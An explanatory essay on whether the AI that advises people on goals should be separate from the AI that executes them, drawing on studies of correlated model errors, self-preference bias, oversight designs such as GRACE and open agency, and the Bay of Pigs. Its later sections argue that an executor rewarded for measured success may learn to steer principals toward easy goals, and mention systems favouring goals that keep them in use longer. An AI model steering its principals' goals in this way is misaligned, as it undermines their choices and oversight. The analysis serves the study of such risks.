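# Should the AI that advises on goals be separate from the AI that carries them out?

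## What goal advice and execution are

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems both to think about what they want and to get things done. A chatbot that helps someone consider a career change can then write the job applications and, if it has access to an email account, send them. Conversations with chatbots about personal and moral decisions are becoming more common, according to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). A commentary in The Japan Times said the industry could move toward AI that gives recommendations and leaves the decision to people, or toward AI that takes control on their behalf. The same system can do both jobs, or separate systems can do one each.

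Goal advice is advice on what to aim for and how to rank competing aims. It excludes advice on how to reach an aim that somebody has already chosen. Authorisation is the decision, between advice and execution, to adopt a goal and permit action on it. Execution is choosing and taking the steps to achieve an adopted goal. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf all this is done. The adviser is the system that gives the goal advice, and the executor is the system that carries out the goal. One system can be both.

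The board of a regional health authority that cannot afford everything it would like to do might ask an AI system whether to aim for shorter waiting lists, longer lives or smaller health inequalities between rich and poor districts. After hearing the answer, the board votes for shorter waiting lists, and an AI system runs the bookings and moves money between clinics for the rest of the year. In this example, the board is the principal, the answer it receives is goal advice, its vote is authorisation, and the bookings and transfers are execution.

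When the principal is one person at a keyboard, authorisation is easy to overlook because it may take a second and leave no record. Even so, people seem to treat it as separate from advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from their preferred values, even when its recommendation did not come from those values. When they considered the same advisers for tasks that gave the AI more autonomy, the preference weakened and more of them opted out. These were opinions about imagined tasks, based on earlier impressions, but they suggest that people can like an AI's advice without being willing to let it act on that advice.

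### Where goals stop and means begin

For the board, cutting waiting lists is a means to better health, but for the booking system it is the end that all other choices serve. Filling more appointments is in turn a means for the booking system and an end for the software that sends reminders. The board's own end can also be a means, since a finance ministry may value the region's health partly because healthy people can work. Nothing in the aims themselves marks where means become goals, so the distinction has to be drawn relative to a chosen aim, and the natural choice is the one that the principal has authorised.

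As a working test, a question is about goals if two principals who have authorised the same aim and agree on every forecast could still want different answers to it because they care differently about other things. Otherwise, it is about means.

Before the vote, the board has authorised only the general goal of better health. Suppose it has £20 million to spend, and every member accepts a forecast that the money will buy either 9,000 routine operations, a screening programme that adds 3,000 years of life across the region, or clinics in the poorest districts that add 1,800 years of life there. The members could still vote for three different options, so the question is about goals. After the vote, someone asks whether text messages or letters lead to fewer missed appointments. Any board that wants shorter waiting lists will want whichever works better for the price, so this is a question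 about means.

A harder case is deciding which operations to book first. Booking the quick ones first shortens the list fastest, but it puts cataracts ahead of complicated hip repairs, so some people in a lot of pain wait longer. Two boards that both voted for shorter lists might well disagree about this rule, so choosing it raises a question about goals in the middle of execution. This probably happens a lot, since no board foresees every trade-off when it votes and people often revise their goals while acting on them.

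The test is rough, because nearly every choice, even the wording of the reminder, has some side effect that somebody cares about. A board that treated all of these choices as questions about goals would have too many to discuss. A choice should count as one if the principal would want to hear about the difference it makes. Forecasts can also contain hidden value judgements. For example, a figure for "people waiting" that leaves out patients who have not yet managed to see a family doctor already favours some districts over others.

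### How strong the advice is

Advice about goals varies in how much of the decision it leaves to the principal. An adviser that only supplies facts tells the board what £20 million would buy under each aim. It goes further if it clarifies what the board already values, for instance by noting that members have twice voted extra money to the poorest districts and may care more about inequality than they admit. It leaves less to the board if it proposes an aim nobody had raised, such as better care for the dying, and less still if it recommends one aim over the rest. At the extreme, the adviser makes the decision and the board votes only as a formality.

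Philosophers have explored most of this range in work on the artificial moral adviser, software that would help people make moral decisions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. One of its examples resembles the health authority's case. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they sickened and killed more people. An artificial adviser could gather the figures on a disease, estimate how it will spread, and point policymakers to the most effective response that respects privacy and autonomy as far as possible.

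In this design the user supplies the moral criteria, so any conclusion about what the user ought to do carries the condition "if these are your principles". Such conditional advice is fairly weak, since two boards with opposite priorities could both accept it. But Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could also question users about what they find acceptable, work out rules from the answers, rank the options, and suggest values the user had not considered. Ideally, they write, it would work as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". They would also have a panel of experts build in moral filters, which would settle some questions before the user asked anything. The software would never recommend killing or stealing, for example.

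In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) compare three designs for AI moral advisers. An exhaustive adviser makes the moral decision and the user follows it. An auxiliary adviser works from values the user has entered, and they put Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal in this group. A Socratic adviser mainly asks questions and points out vague terms and contradictions. Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic kind because they want people to understand moral reasons for themselves, and fear that people will lose this skill if a machine reasons for them. They suspect that users of an auxiliary adviser will think their moral work is done once they have entered their values, and will defer to the adviser from then on.

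Giubilini and Savulescu expect something closer to the opposite. If a committed utilitarian (someone who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences) hears that she should give away most of her income, she may well decide that her principles were too demanding and revise them. So the disagreement is about how people behave when advice surprises them, whether they argue with it or go along with it, and philosophy can't settle that.

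Landes and colleagues add that the strength of advice depends on how the listener takes it as well as on its wording, which matters for any such scale. "Are you *sure* you want to order steak?" is grammatically a question, but from a trusted authority it works as a ruling. A health board that entered its priorities three years ago and has approved every ranking since has let the adviser decide, even if the minutes record the decisions as the board's. Through habit, the board has made a handoff, a transfer of the decision from people to AI.

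Even clarifying what a principal values takes judgement. Suppose the board adopts a target for reducing inequality in spring and drops it in autumn, after a bad set of figures. The board may have changed its mind or lost its nerve, and an adviser that serves "the board's own values" has to decide which. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. Holding users to their old values ignores real changes of mind, but accepting every revision indulges weakness of will. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which adviser and user owe each other reasons. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is large and abrupt, but it has no veto. It therefore does more than support the user, without substituting its own judgement for theirs. Lang also doubts that a Socratic adviser could be free of values, since something has to govern which questions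 it asks. Choosing which facts to supply involves values too. Reporting waiting times by district draws the board's attention to inequality that a regional average alone would hide.

Recommending goals and settling them make most sense if moral expertise exists and a machine can have it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* treats that assumption as something nobody has properly examined. The health board may not need a machine with moral expertise, since it could reasonably listen to a recommendation based on a good prediction of what its members would endorse after a year's study.

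Today's assistants fall at more than one point on the scale. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with the advice that users of a Reddit relationship forum had voted for, across 11,565 posts. The models were validating, cautious and only weakly directive. On posts about abuse or threats to safety where the forum largely agreed, they recommended leaving about half as often as people did. They seem to clarify more readily than they recommend, which may not be a good thing in such cases.

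Other conversations go much further. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a Claude model to grade how far users handed over value judgements, from getting help to clarify their own values to systematically outsourcing moral judgement. The model also graded, on a separate scale, how far users handed over decisions and actions that involve their values. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations reached the most severe level on each scale. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

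Separate scales for goals and execution are useful because a person can delegate one without the other. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a local forest, knows that a development would clear it, and is too busy to write to the planners, so they have an AI draft the letter. That person has delegated part of the execution but not the goal. Someone else might ask an AI whether the forest matters and then write the letter unaided.

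### Answering against acting, and doing against checking

The split between goal advice and execution is easy to confuse with the split between AI that answers questions and AI that acts. The best-known version of the second comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. An earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box*, defines an oracle in much the same way, as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions.

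These types describe how a system affects the world, whereas goal advice is defined by what the system's answers are about. If the health authority asks an oracle for the cheapest timetable that would clear the list by March, the oracle's answer is not goal advice. A genie could run the bookings without helping to decide what they are for. A sovereign might also have received its objectives from someone else. The guide counts an AI that simply works in an office as a sovereign.

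The types also overlap. Bostrom thought that each could more or less emulate the others, and that the line between genies and sovereigns was fine. A genie that describes its plan before acting is partly working as an oracle, and an oracle works much like a genie if it writes blueprints for people to follow to the letter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and classes a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already argued that a powerful oracle still needs goals, if only to decide how to think and what to find out. Confining the health authority's adviser to text therefore doesn't guarantee that it has no aims of its own, which is why some researchers want to build systems such as "Scientist AI" that explain the world without trying to change it.

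People also confuse this division with the one between doing a task and checking it, partly because engineers often call a second model an "advisor" when its job is to help with means rather than goals. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), one model carries out a task and can consult a stronger one before a step, when the work stalls, or just before delivery. The advisor cannot use tools, take actions or submit the answer. The executor may follow, adapt or ignore its guidance. If the advisor's final review shows that the work is off track, the executor gets one more round of revision.

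That separates advice from action, but the task stays fixed. A similar adviser at the health authority would catch double bookings and suggest better timetables. It would have no reason to ask whether shorter lists were a good goal. A goal adviser could do its whole job without looking at a booking.

### AI that only advises

The simplest way to separate goal advice from execution is to build AI that advises people on how to act well and leaves the action to them. Chris Leong, an AI safety researcher, calls such systems "wise AI advisors". In his series *Wise AI Wednesdays*, he contrasts them with "agents that act directly in the world".

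Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, considers four ways to build a wise AI adviser. Developers could train separate models to imitate particular people they consider wise, or train one model directly on human examples and ratings of wise answers. They could also try to work out what wisdom is and build a system on those principles, or have a model pick suitable sayings from a fixed stock. Leong favours imitation because it is easier to check whether a given person would say something than whether it is wise, and because advisers modelled on different people will disagree, which should stop users from trusting any of them too much. His main fear about the direct method is that a model trained hard to seem wise to its raters will end up working against them. He calls these assessments "hot-takes" and concedes that the wisest people may refuse to take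 part.

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* raises other difficulties. Developers may let their own interests bias the advice, for instance by playing down catastrophic risks from AI. Trustworthy advisers may also take too long to build, and they could lead people to gradually give up making decisions altogether.

A more basic limit of Leong's arrangement is that somebody has to do the work. A machine that waits for instructions and consent needs a person to give them. *Superintelligence 15* notes that this can be slow and expensive, perhaps enough that closely supervised systems lose out to more autonomous ones. The health authority could keep its board in charge of the goal, but it seems unlikely to go back to clerks for every booking and transfer once an AI can handle them. Advice-only AI addresses whether AI should act at all. The authority, like anyone else who already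 relies on AI to act, will use AI for both jobs and has to decide whether one system should do both.

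## Degrees of separation between two AI systems

A health authority that buys one AI system to advise its board on goals and another to run bookings may get very little separation, because both could be the same language model with different instructions. They could also be unrelated products from rival companies. Between these extremes, an adviser and an executor can differ in their prompts, memory, weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), training objectives, developers and owners. Each difference removes some, but not all, of the ways the executor's work can influence the advice or the same mistake can end up in both systems.

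### From separate prompts to separate owners

The simplest arrangement is one model in one long conversation, with two sets of instructions. One prompt asks the model to help the board compare aims. The other tells it to run the bookings, and the model is then given access to the booking software. This helps somewhat, because the board sees the advice before anything happens and can keep the software disconnected until it has voted. But when the board asks in autumn whether shorter waiting lists are still the right goal, the conversation will contain months of the model's own bookings, which may well affect its answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that language models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn than when it appears in a fresh conversation.

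The authority can avoid this by giving the adviser its own memory, so that it starts without the record of the bookings, though the gain may be modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts, then had a model look for them either in the original session or in a fresh one. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not reliably worse than the fresh review. The trial tested finding mistakes in documents, so it is at best a hint about advice on goals.

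With separate memories, the adviser also needs a way to learn what happened during the year. If the executor writes a summary, it controls what the adviser learns. Staff could write the summary instead, or the adviser could read the raw booking data. Either way, the two systems are still copies of one model, so they will share any bias from training, such as a bias toward goals that are easy to count.

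If two models have separate weights, an odd habit in one, or a change someone secretly made to it, doesn't automatically appear in the other. How much else differs depends on how their developers made them. Two models from the same company may share most of their training data and methods, and may have been rewarded for much the same behaviour.

Training objectives matter more for conflicts of interest, which arise when training rewards an adviser for something other than what serves the principal. If a developer rewards both the executor and the adviser for every completed appointment, the adviser may come to favour aims that produce lots of appointments, even though the two systems have different weights. Rewarding the adviser for something else, such as predicting what board members would endorse after a year's study, removes that particular incentive. One proposal goes further by never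 rewarding the adviser for anything its answers bring about in the world, a property called consequence invariance. Different objectives don't guarantee different knowledge, though. If both systems learned about health care from the same documents, mostly about waiting times, both may overrate waiting times.

The authority can also buy the two systems from different companies. A company that sells both and charges for each booking earns more when the adviser steers the board toward goals that need many bookings. Buying the adviser from another company removes that incentive, if that company has no stake in the first.

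Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that AI oversight in general requires a judge outside both the system and its provider, because a football team that officiates at its own match isn't refereeing at all. Sawaf accepts that the judge needs to see inside the system, and so wants an outside layer that stays connected to it while it runs. The argument is conceptual, and it applies better to a referee than to an adviser. A board can still learn something from an adviser with a commercial interest if it knows what the interest is and can check some of the advice.

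These differences don't fall into a simple order, because one company can train two models on very different objectives, and two companies can sell products that are nearly the same underneath. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The authority should therefore ask about prompts, memory, weights, objectives and owners separately, since buying from two companies shows only that the owners differ.

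### Separate roles

Most proposals for dividing up an AI system's work start by separating roles. Eric Drexler contrasts the usual picture of advanced AI, a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans, with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, people prompt generative models with a goal, and the models produce many different proposals, most of which are discarded. Other systems critique and compare the proposals and help select one. Task-focused agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while further systems monitor the results and guide revisions.

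At the health authority, several models might draft plans for shortening the waiting lists, such as weekend clinics or operations in private hospitals. Critics would estimate what the plans would cost and look for problems. If the managers chose weekend clinics, a booking agent would get £2 million and three months to fill them. The agent would need to know very little about why the authority wanted shorter lists, and it would have little room to shorten them in an unexpected way.

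Drexler thinks the open agency model suits work like building a factory or developing a drug, which needs many skills over a long period, while a single agent may be fine for driving a car. He defines the open agency by its roles and relationships, not by which systems fill them, so one very capable model could in principle write the proposals, criticise them and carry out the chosen one.

An open agency can therefore have a lot of separation or almost none. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, and giving them a separate role doesn't make them so. A critic that runs on the same weights as the planner may miss whatever the planner missed.

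The open agency also starts too late to advise on goals, since it receives the goal as a prompt and its proposals are about how to reach it. Drexler mentions that AI could give people a fuller picture of their situation and options, but leaves that for later.

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan, and some way of carrying plans out. In a person these are hard to separate, but different parties can supply them. Someone who wants to sell her house can describe it to an estate agent, hear a plan for the sale, and carry it out herself. The estate agent is then a planning adviser, and she is the actor. If he also surveys the house and studies the market, he supplies some of the understanding too. If she tells him to sell it and goes on holiday, he plans and acts, and she supplies only the goal.

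In each version she arrives already wanting to sell. The estate agent is badly placed to give her goal advice, such as whether to sell at all, because he earns a commission only if she does. Planners don't always have such a motive. A security consultant can plan a burglary of a client's office without wanting to steal anything. It is less clear whether developers can build AI systems that plan very well for any goal but have no goals of their own, and the answer affects how useful a separate planner would be.

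### GRACE

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary AI agents for working out what is effective and what is right in a single step, which prevents anyone from inspecting or challenging the moral part on its own. GRACE, the Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, splits that step into three.

The Moral Module runs first. It holds a list of rules, each linking a kind of fact to a kind of action that it counts in favour of, and it ranks some of the rules against each other. It finds the rules that apply to the situation, drops any that a higher-ranked rule defeats, and passes on the kinds of action that are permissible. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which could be a language model. It picks the specific action of a permitted kind that it predicts will work best. The Guard then checks that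 the action is of a permitted kind, and blocks it if not.

A Moral Advisor, which could be a person or an expert committee, is outside the system. When the Moral Advisor sees a bad decision, it states what the system should have done and why. If the fault lay in the rules, the Moral Module revises them.

The worked example is an imaginary therapy assistant that has one rule to protect private information and another to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy rule covers his location and no rule favours calling for help, so the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the Moral Module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy. The patient then sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting now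 outranks privacy, but the Moral Module has no ranking between reporting harm and following the patient's wishes, so it permits both and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module.

GRACE leaves the choice between respecting the patient's wish and protecting his life to the part designed to find what works, which is strange because the choice is clearly a question of values. The same thing would happen at the health authority whenever two rules conflicted and nobody had ranked them. Sending such conflicts to a person would keep the value judgement out of execution, although an emergency might not leave time for that.

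The Moral Module is further from the executor than most second systems would be, because it applies explicit logic and people can read its rules. But something still has to recognise that "I'm going to the park" reveals a location. If every module relies on the same language model for this, its misreadings will affect them all. Nobody has yet measured how serious that problem is. Jahn and colleagues demonstrate GRACE on the therapy example and point to two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and one for language models. They leave tests of how reliable it is, and how much it reduces performance, to future work.

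### Chang's three branches

*A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Chang, 2025) describes a system modeled on the three branches of government. A language model is the executive and produces text. A component called DIKE is the legislature and sets ethical limits, and another called ERIS is the judiciary and challenges DIKE's decisions in light of local culture. In constitutional theory, separation of powers requires much more than giving the branches different names.

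DIKE works on emotional tone. To build it, Chang had GPT-4 rewrite a set of letters in seven tones, from despair to joy, and then pick out the main emotions in every version. The emotion counts for each tone form its profile, and DIKE classifies a new text by finding the profile it most resembles. An administrator decides which tones are acceptable. When a text falls outside that range, DIKE proposes changes and ERIS argues against them.

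The two systems start their debate at a "contentiousness" level of 90%. The program divides this by 1.2 before each round and stops when it drops below 10%, which gives twelve rounds. If the two still disagree, a human moderator steps in. In one of Chang's examples, a complaint that immigrants are "flooding" into the country and "stealing jobs" becomes a calmer statement about how many people arrived and how this affects the job market.

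Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so he used love letters instead. He tested DIKE on only 24 letters that he had set aside. It was 11.3 percentage points more accurate at identifying their tone than GPT-4 was without any special preparation, a difference of about three letters. The answer key averaged the judgements of GPT-4, Gemini and five students. GPT-4 produced DIKE's training material, competed against it and helped to mark the results, so there was little independence in a system meant to provide checks and balances. Chang gives no figures for how well ERIS worked.

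Neither GRACE nor Chang's framework gives the kind of goal advice the health board needs. GRACE can require actions, such as reporting harm, as well as forbid them, but its rules don't help anyone decide what therapy should aim at. The Moral Advisor brings in values from outside, but it uses them to correct the machine, not to help a principal choose. DIKE enforces a range that an administrator has already picked. ERIS comes closest, since it can argue that a limit is wrong for a particular culture, but its argument is still about limits rather than goals. Either design might stop a booking system from pushing emergency patients down the list, but neither would help the board decide whether shorter lists are worth more than a screening programme.

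### When both systems make the same mistake

One reason to have two systems is that one may catch the other's mistakes. The adviser might recommend shorter waiting lists because it has misread a table, and the executor, which works with the same figures every day, might flag the error. How often this happens depends on how often both get the same cases wrong.

Suppose each system errs on a share p of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on p² of cases, which is 1% when p is 10%. If their errors are correlated, the share is

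p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the two systems always err together. At ρ = 0.6 the sum is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, the adviser gets 100 wrong. An executor with independent errors would get 90 of those right and could object. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the executor would get only 36 right. Even if the authority then settled every disagreement correctly, it would do about as well with a single adviser that had an error rate of 6.4%.

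A correlation of 0.6 between errors is realistic for strong recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from a general test, the models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have, close to the 7.4 times that the formula gives for two models with that accuracy. On 300 pairs from a dataset of human preferences about safety, they were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. Two such models would both be wrong on about 21% of cases, against 8% if their errors were independent.

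Two models may make the same errors because some questions are hard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much this contributes. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence bears on another, and the right answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions that divided people to a similar degree, which keeps the effect of difficulty and removes any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of it.

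AI systems' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are correlations in how far off the forecasts were, so the formula above doesn't apply to them, but they suggest that a second AI forecast adds much less than a second human one.

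When two systems are wrong in different ways, their disagreement at least gives a warning, but often they are wrong in the same way. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, pairs of models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the 60% figure held for the health authority's two systems, they would give the same wrong answer in about 38 of the 64 cases in 1,000 where both were wrong.

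Most of the easier kinds of separation do little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that models with the same style of prompt were no more likely to err together than models with different styles. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so separate weights help more when the models also differ in other ways. Among the leading models, changing company made almost no difference, with an error correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Google models.

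Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but the increase was only 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards. They also found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, even when they come from different companies. Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too.

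Pairing a leading model with a small, openly available one did help in Hossain and colleagues' tests, lowering the correlation between their errors to 0.07. But the small models were wrong on about a third of the cases. When two systems have error rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, both err on a share pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)) of cases. On the study's averages, an adviser built on a leading model would err on about 110 cases in 1,000. A second leading model would get about 57 of those right and be wrong on another 57 where the adviser was right. A small model would get about 62 of the adviser's errors right but be wrong on roughly 290 cases where the adviser was right. With the small model instead of the second leading one, the authority would catch five more mistakes but have to look into more than 200 extra false alarms.

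All of these studies use questions with an answer key, even if the key is only what most people said. Goal advice usually has no key, so nobody can calculate the correlation for it directly. A shared bias would also be harder to notice in goal advice. If an adviser and an executor both underrate care for the dying, they will seem to agree, and the board may find this reassuring. However, a key that records majority opinion counts a reasonable minority view as an error, so part of the measured correlation may come from models sharing a defensible view.

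### Models that favour their own work

Another problem arises when the adviser has to judge something the executor wrote. Suppose the board collects five proposals for next year's goals, one from the booking system, and asks the adviser to rank them. If both systems run on the same model, the adviser may rank the booking system's proposal too high.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models from four developers and 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven, so that a model wouldn't look biased just because it wrote good answers.

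All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using a sibling model might not solve the problem, because models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models from other families did. But that figure includes their rankings of their own answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model that disagreed with the rest may sometimes have been right.

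Other evidence is more mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own outputs, 9 marked them down and 3 showed almost no bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies were largely measuring uncertainty. A model that can't answer a question will also struggle to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. They replaced models' own wrong answers with equally wrong answers from other models and checked how the judges' votes changed. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant, and uncertainty accounted for around 90% of the measured effect on average.

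Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to explain the medical results. A judge that is guessing tends to rank every answer near the middle, which raises bad answers and lowers good ones. Claude Opus 5's answers came first in the combined rankings, yet it still placed them almost a full place higher than the other models did. Ansari and colleagues suspect that models respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning, since the effect was slightly smaller when the models could see who had written what. If so, the board would gain little by removing the names from the five proposals. It might do better to have someone rewrite them in the same format before the adviser reads them.

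## Why a system that acts may give biased advice on goals

The directorate of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that ran the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba also assessed its chances of success. In February 1961 its officers gave President Kennedy a paper setting out three options. They dismissed small guerrilla groups as unworkable and argued for a surprise landing, which they thought had a good chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. In April about 1,500 Cuban exiles, whom the CIA had recruited, trained and armed, landed on Cuba's south coast hoping to set off an uprising, but Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

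Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's Inspector General, spent six months investigating the failed invasion of Cuba. *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* (Kirkpatrick, 1961) traced part of the failure to a small intelligence unit. The head of the project had put the unit in the section planning the invasion, under the Marine colonel who led that section. The unit received all the information about Cuba and interpreted it for the invasion plans. Kirkpatrick had no doubt that this arrangement influenced the project's conclusion that a landing would trigger an uprising, at a time when the CIA had no organised resistance on the island to work with. He thought people "working day and night to prepare the invasion" should not have judged whether an uprising would follow.

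Better information was available. Official estimates gave Castro 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia. Recent studies by analysts outside the project suggested that a calm reappraisal was needed, but none took place. The exiles were getting restless, Guatemala wanted them out of their training camps, and calling off the landing would have been a public embarrassment. Kirkpatrick recommended that in future a body with no part in clandestine operations should estimate every major plan's chances of success.

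This conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. Kirkpatrick put most of the blame on poor organisation, staffing and leadership. Very few of the staff spoke Spanish, and 17 of the 42 main operational officers ranked in the bottom third of their grade. Kennedy also cancelled air strikes the night before the landing. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) describes a formal rebuttal in which the directorate argued that this had deprived the plan of a real chance of success. Warner himself thinks the CIA's leaders assumed that Kennedy would send in US troops rather than let the exiles lose, and that they had forgotten why their 1954 coup in Guatemala worked.

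The plan did get one outside opinion, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces and were not running the operation. They evaluated an early version favourably, but later said that they had heard the final plan only orally and had thought of it as the CIA's business. An independent judge is not much use without good information or a sense of responsibility for the answer. Kirkpatrick's independence was open to question. Warner mentions a rumour that Kirkpatrick wanted to run the directorate he was criticising, and *Bay of Pigs Volume V* (2016), part of the CIA's draft history of the affair, calls his published accounts "obviously self-serving".

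Much of this advice was about means, because Kennedy already wanted Castro gone. But he also had to decide whether that aim was worth the risk of a public disaster, and for that he relied on forecasts from people who had spent a year preparing the operation.

### From reward to advice

An AI system that advises a health board and then runs its bookings has no career to protect. The case for expecting bias has to start from how developers train it, and it needs four premises:

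1. Training rewards the executor for measured success.
2. Some goals are easier to reach, or to measure, than others.
3. The executor also gives goal advice, and its advice can change which goal the principal adopts.
4. What the executor learns from its rewards also shapes its advice.

If all four are true, the advice will lean towards goals the executor scores well on, whether or not they are best for the principal.

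Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of simulated health boards. The system advises each board, carries out the goal the board picks, and earns one point if it meets the year's target. It meets 90% of waiting-list targets but only 50% of screening targets. Advice that makes a board 10 percentage points more likely to choose waiting lists over screening then raises the expected score by

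0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04 points.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, so over thousands of boards the system will tend to learn to recommend the easier goal, even without intending to. Like a doctor who sells the drugs she prescribes, it benefits from giving one kind of advice. It would gain nothing if the two goals were equally easy or if boards ignored its advice.

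Developers train many AI agents on tasks that a program or another model can score. The effect of success after training is less clear. If the weights no longer change, a good year for the health authority doesn't change the booking system. But the system's provider may win a new contract and may keep selling whichever version wins the most contracts, which could have an effect similar to training, only more slowly.

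Goals differ in how easy they are to reach and measure. The authority can count its waiting list every month, whereas the extra years of life from screening arrive over decades, and nobody can tell which patients it saved. But ease is also a good reason to choose a goal. A board with £20 million to spend might sensibly prefer a likely success to a gamble. Advice is biased only if the adviser gives ease more weight than the board would, and this is hard to spot because the adviser can cite the same facts for sound advice and biased advice.

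The best evidence on whether AI advice can change what people choose comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep. When people used a search engine that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would give. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% picked one. The five models tested were about equally persuasive.

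The stakes were low, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar. A health board can debate its goals for weeks and consult its own staff, so it should be harder to sway than the participants were. But it has nothing like a blurb or sample chapter to check the advice against.

The most doubtful premise is that rewards for execution shape the advice. In the simulation they do, because the developer scores advice and execution together. But a developer could also train the system to carry out goals that somebody else has set, and train its advice separately on people's ratings. The system would then never have been rewarded for steering a board, so any bias would have to carry over from execution to advice as a habit. This might happen to some extent. Khullar and colleagues found that models often judge their own earlier actions too kindly, but that is very different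 from recommending easy goals.

So the argument gives a good reason to expect bias if the developer scored advice and execution together during training, and a much weaker reason otherwise. Before buying a system for both jobs, the authority could ask the developer whether it trained the system this way. Training that never rewards advice for its results would prevent bias from arising this way.

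Bias can also come from other interests. A system may score better if it changes what the principal wants. Its provider may profit more from some goals than others. The system may also favour goals that bring it more resources or keep it in use for longer. These biases need different remedies. Changing supplier, for example, does not address the rewards in the adviser's own training.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

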